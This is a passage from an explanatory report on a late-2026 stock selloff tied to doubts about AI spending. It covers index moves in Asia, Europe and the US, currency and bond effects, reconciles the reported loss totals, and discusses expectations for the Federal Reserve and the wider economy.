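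Asian exchanges open after New York closes, so most of their falls came a day after New York's. Taiwan's main index lost 4.5% on November 6, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Shares Fall 4.51% as Turnover Reaches NT$1.25 Trillion* (2026). It then gained 10% in a week and lost 17.5% the week after. The closing figures for November 20 come from Xinhua's *Taiwan stocks record third-largest single-day decline* (2026) for Taiwan, and from Kageyama's *Asia shares drop on AI worries, echoing Wall Street's decline* (2026) for Japan and South Korea. The monthly losses in the table come from 中财网's *AI可持续疑虑重创科技股 11月成18年最差* (2026) and dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien Europa Schluss* (2026).

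| Index | Date | Close | Change that day | Longer change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan weighted index | November 6 | 39,701.64 | −4.5% | – | EconoTimes |
| Taiwan weighted index | November 20 | 36,033.29 | −6.2% | −17.5% in the week | Xinhua |
| Kospi (South Korea) | November 20 | 4,869.12 | −5.2% | −10.7% in November | Kageyama; 中财网 |
| Nikkei 225 (Japan) | November 20 | 56,436.65 | −5.1% | −4.8% in November | Kageyama; 中财网 |
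| EuroStoxx 50 (euro area) | November 30 | 6,092.09 | +0.05% | −0.6% in November | dpa-AFX |

Sometimes other markets fell before New York. On November 20, Taipei lost 6.2% hours before the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3%. American selling the day before had helped cause Taipei's loss, and American investors woke up to news of it.

Asian shares fell again on November 25. Lai (2026) reported in *Asian stocks mostly decline as AI shares tumble after a retreat* that the Kospi was down 6.2% at 4,697.51, with SK Hynix down 11.1%. The Nikkei was down 2.8% at 57,011.62. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, had lost 14.8%.

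### Funds and currencies

Supply chains don't explain why plastics makers in Taiwan lost more than chip makers. On November 20, plastics and chemicals shares fell 8.4% and financial shares 5.8%, while TSMC fell 4.8%. Only 16 shares rose. If TSMC made up 40% of the index, the rest of the market must have lost

(6.23 − 0.4 × 4.76) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 7.2%

Some Taiwanese AI shares were hard to sell that day. Taiwan does not let a share fall more than 10% in a day, and the chip designer MediaTek and the power equipment maker Delta Electronics both hit that limit. Funds that needed cash but could not sell these shares had to raise it elsewhere. That could have spread the losses, but selling out of ordinary fear would look much the same.

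Taiwan restricted short sellers, who use borrowed shares to bet on falling prices. It issued its third set of limits of the month on November 21, the Korean news site iNews24 reported in *대만, 증시 폭락에 비상* (2026). From November 23, investors could not sell borrowed shares below the previous day's closing price and had to put up collateral of 150% instead of 130%. Taiwan's index was down another 5% on November 25, so short selling was probably not the main cause of the decline.

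Currency moves can add to a foreign investor's loss. With a local return *r* and a change *c* in the currency, the investor's return is

(1 + *r*)(1 + *c*) − 1

An American who owns Korean shares that fall 7% while the won falls 2% against the dollar loses 8.9% in dollars. AsiaOne's *Asian shares head for worst week since 2020 as AI rout deepens* (2026) reported that the dollar rose that week to its highest level since April 2025 against a group of major currencies. But the yen gained about 0.3% against the dollar on the day the Nikkei lost 5.1%, so an American owner of Japanese shares lost slightly less than a Japanese owner. Currency moves therefore can't have contributed much to the fall in Tokyo.

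Europe has fewer large AI companies. The STOXX 600, an index of European shares, set a record after the Democrats' victory and closed the month at 643.92, slightly down, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest's *ภาวะตลาดหุ้นยุโรป* (2026). *Europa-Schluss* (2026) reported that the EuroStoxx 50 fell to its lowest level since May on November 25, but it soon recovered. India's Sensex rose 2.4% that day to a six-month high. If funds had been raising cash all over the world, they could easily have sold shares in Europe and India. But the losses were largest where chip companies dominate the index, which suggests that investors were mainly reducing their bets on AI.

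### What held up

Owning other US shares gave little protection during the week of November 16, when the Dow lost 8.0% and the Nasdaq 10.0%. According to a Goldman Sachs trading note quoted by AsiaOne, asset managers and hedge funds were net buyers of some consumer and financial shares on November 19 while selling "macro products," which usually means index funds and futures. Selling an S&P 500 fund also pushes down the shares of banks and grocers, so more than 90% of the companies in the index could fall that day even as funds bought some bank shares.

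Bank and industrial stocks had also fallen on November 5, when JPMorgan and Boeing each lost 4%. The Dow, which includes both companies, fell 2.2% in November according to 中财网, slightly less than the other main US indexes.

The pattern changed in the last week of November. On November 24 the Nasdaq lost 1.5% while the Dow gained 0.9%, Lai reported. On November 27 technology shares led instead, gaining 2.8% while health care shares gained only 0.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jordi Visser on the December Fed pivot that revives AI stocks* (2026). Health care held up again on December 4, when technology shares lost more than 3.8%, and by then it was moving independently of technology, as a shelter from technology losses should.

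Government bonds helped on the worst days, when buyers pushed yields down. They did less well over a whole month. The 10-year US yield was 4.888% on November 4 and 5.02% on December 4, so an investor who bought at the lower yield would now have a bond worth

4.888 × (1 − 1.0502⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.0502 + 100 ÷ 1.0502¹⁰ ≈ $99.0

for every $100 invested. After a month's interest of about 40 cents, the loss was 0.6%. The S&P 500 lost 5.1% between the same two dates.

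Gold and bitcoin fell along with stocks, so neither protected investors from the selloff. Gold traded at $3,533.40 an ounce on November 20 and was heading for a weekly loss of 9%, nearly as large as the Nasdaq's. Gold pays no interest, so it becomes less attractive when investors expect higher rates. Bitcoin fell below $50,000 for the first time since 2024, according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

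Prices on November 5, 19 and 20 suggest that investors were trying to get out of shares in general. They couldn't all do so, since every seller needs a buyer, but they could refuse to pay the old prices. From November 24 on, there is better evidence that investors were moving money from AI companies into other companies.

### November 24 to 30

The relief over Nvidia lasted one day. On November 24 the S&P 500 fell 0.5%, its eighth loss in nine sessions, and Anthropic's shares closed at $81.90, below their offer price.

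The next morning looked like the start of another rout. Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks about 4% as AI rout, fresh Trump tariffs spook Wall* (2026) reported the Nasdaq Composite down 900 points, or 3.8%, at 11:28 a.m. The Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20% below its record close, the usual threshold for a bear market. Nvidia was down 8.7% and Dell 7%, even though Dell had just raised its revenue and profit forecasts.

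The Trump administration had also proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners, including an extra 20% on Chinese goods. Art Hogan, chief market strategist at B. Riley Wealth, thought the tariffs were overshadowing the day's economic data. Doubts about AI probably mattered more than the tariffs that morning. Tariffs on goods should hurt Apple, which imports most of what it sells, more than Alphabet, but Apple was down only 1.7% while Alphabet was down 5%.

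Shares began to recover within hours, although Chris Brigati, chief investment officer at the financial firm SWBC, had seen little reason for them to do so without evidence that AI spending would pay off. The Nasdaq closed at about 23,585, after regaining more than 80% of its late-morning loss. It rose 2.3% in a shortened session on November 27, after Thanksgiving.

US shares had their best week since April 2025, but nearly all of the gain came on Monday, November 23, when the Nasdaq rose 6.5%. It rose just 0.2% over the remaining three sessions.

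On November 30 the Nasdaq rose 1.4% and the S&P 500 rose 0.6%, according to the Associated Press's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). Anthropic jumped 15.9%. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model, the first and usually the most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security. Delays don't usually lift a share price, but investors may have liked the caution or the postponed spending. They may also have been buying back a share that had fallen a long way, since other AI shares rose too. The data storage company Seagate gained 10.6%.

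### The month's totals

| Index or share | Close on November 30 | November | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | about 24,470 | −2.7% | 中财网 |
| S&P 500 | – | −2.6% | 中财网 |
| Dow | 50,823.73 | −2.2% | Revell; 中财网 |
| Nasdaq-100 | 27,065.43 | more than −4% | EconoTimes |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | – | about −12% | calculated below |
| Nvidia | – | −24.5% | 中财网 |

The Nasdaq-100 figure comes from EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026).

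The S&P 500's loss for November is less certain. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Was Down 3.7% So Far in November* (2026) gave a reading from 1:24 p.m. on the last day of the month. To finish the month down 2.6%, the index would have had to rise 1.1% in the last two and a half hours of trading. It gained 0.6% over the whole day, so the 3.7% and 2.6% figures can both be right only if the index was down about 0.5% for the day at 1:24 p.m.

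In early December 24/7 Wall St. reported that the chip index had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. It fell more than 15% in October, which leaves about

1 − 0.75 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 12%

for November.

The broad indexes lost 2% or 3% in November, which is mild for such a frightening month, even if it was the Nasdaq's worst November in 18 years. ABC News' *'Gut check'* (2026) counted it as the market's third monthly decline in a row. Month-end figures don't show the Nasdaq's 12% fall from its November 4 close or most of the recovery that followed.

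### The drop on December 4

By December 3 the Nasdaq had climbed to 24,773, its highest close listed in the calendar since November 13. The next day it lost 2.4% and closed at 24,186.78, almost exactly where it had ended the previous week.

Two reports set off the selling. Semafor wrote that Nvidia, which had already delayed filing its quarterly accounts in November, would probably miss that day's deadline. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter. Xinhua, citing media reports, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below target, which implies a target of about $62 billion.

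The news about OpenAI was probably the more important of the two. Most of the bad news in November had been about politics, one executive or the price of a new share, but this was evidence that one of the largest buyers of computing power was selling less than it had planned. It also supported Steve Eisman's worry about Oracle, which was counting on more than $300 billion of future sales to OpenAI. That equals six years of OpenAI's revenue at the current rate. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest level in more than three years.

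CoreWeave was down 12% and Broadcom 8.1% with an hour of trading left, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). In Tokyo, SoftBank had swung from a 15% gain to a 7% loss before New York opened.

OpenAI's latest model had met a muted response, and some of the company's customers may have gone to competitors, so two months of flat revenue do not prove that demand for AI has stopped growing.

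Other companies did well that day. The grocer Kroger rose 3.2% and the cosmetics retailer Ulta Beauty 5.7% after both raised their profit forecasts. The S&P 500 fell anyway because of its makeup. Eight large companies with heavy exposure to AI accounted for more than a third of its value at the end of October, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. If the other two-thirds of the index had stood still, an average fall of

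1.47 ÷ 0.333 ≈ 4.4%

in those eight companies would have been enough to produce the day's loss.

### What investors expected from the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve's next meeting was due to end on December 9. Futures prices implied a roughly 95% chance that it would raise its main interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, even after a report on December 4 showed that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Economists had expected a gain of 85,000. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, though James Knightley, chief international economist at the bank ING, said this was mainly because people had left the workforce.

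The jobs report mainly changed expectations for 2027. Traders now priced in two more rate increases for that year, down from three. The Straits Times reported that Chris Zaccarelli, chief investment officer at Northlight Asset Management, hoped the central bank would skip raising rates at a meeting or two.

At odds of 95%, investors have already allowed for most of the increase:

0.95 × 0.25 ≈ 0.24 percentage points

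An increase on December 9 would therefore exceed their expectations by only about 0.01 points, while waiting would fall short of them by 0.24. Unless the Federal Reserve surprised them, shares were more likely to react to its hints about 2027 than to the decision itself.

Jordi Visser, an investor who follows the world economy, was betting that a change of course in December would revive AI shares and bitcoin. According to 24/7 Wall St., he pointed to lower gas prices, lower inflation expectations and lower rents for computing power. Cheaper computing may help bring down inflation, but it also means less income for the companies that own the chips, which weakens the case for buying AI shares. Visser's claim about rents also contradicts Paul O'Brien's point that rents for old chips were rising, though the two may have been looking at different chips or dates.

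### The $9 trillion estimate

On November 21 the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported that stock markets had lost nearly $9 trillion (*Global stock markets lose nearly $9 trillion as AI selloff rattles investors*, 2026). It is unclear who calculated the figure and from which starting date. The figure is more than twice the $4 trillion in market value that the Nasdaq Composite's companies lost in the week of November 16.

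Both numbers can be right, because Press TV's covers the whole world. Suppose US shares were worth $70 trillion before that week and shares in all other countries another $70 trillion. If US shares fell 8.6%, as the S&P 500 did, and the others fell 4% on average, the total loss was

0.086 × 70 + 0.04 × 70 ≈ $8.8 trillion

The estimate is therefore plausible for a single week, though it may well cover a longer period.

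Kalshi, a company that runs a market for bets on future events, gave a third figure when it announced that $7.5 trillion had been "wiped from stock market." 24/7 Wall St.'s *Stock Market Loses $7.5 Trillion in Worst Streak Since COVID-19* (2026) took this to mean the US market. Kalshi was counting losses over a losing streak, and the S&P 500's losing streak had begun on November 12, two sessions before the week of the $4 trillion loss.

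| Loss | Shares | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 trillion | Nasdaq-100 companies | November 5 |
| More than $4 trillion | Nasdaq Composite companies | November 16 to 20 |
| $7.5 trillion | US market | losing streak to about November 20 |
| Nearly $9 trillion | world markets | unclear, reported November 21 |
| About $1.3 trillion | Nasdaq | all of November |

The last row, from 中财网, is the most useful for judging the month, because the larger totals all leave out the gains that came later. Some of those totals also overlap, so adding them would count the same losses more than once.

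### Effects outside the stock market

Companies that wanted to sell shares were affected first. SB Energy, Firmus and AirTrunk delayed or withdrew their IPOs in September and October, so November's fall can't have caused those decisions. But it made a second attempt harder because, as Institutional Investor reported, neoclouds could hardly sell new shares by late November.

Employment figures show no clear damage from the selloff. Knightley named construction and manufacturing as the only encouraging parts of the November jobs report, and a halt to data center building would show up early in construction jobs. But the government's survey of employers covers the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so it would have missed any layoffs that followed the week of November 16.

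Shareholders may also spend less when they feel poorer. Rebecca Patterson described how lower spending could reduce companies' revenue and lead them to cut jobs. If US households ended up $4 trillion poorer and spent 3 cents less a year for each dollar lost, annual spending would fall by $120 billion, or about 0.4% of the US economy. On November 21, near the market's low, Kalshi's bettors put the chance of a recession in 2027 at 25%. By December, the market had recovered much of the loss, and a University of Michigan survey found that consumer sentiment was higher that month than in November.

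Canceled data centers and smaller budgets would take longer to appear. Dell's higher forecasts suggest that server orders were still growing in late November. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta last published spending figures around the end of October, and companies on that schedule next report in late January or early February. Their published accounts do not yet cover November, so they cannot show whether the selloff has changed what these companies plan to build.
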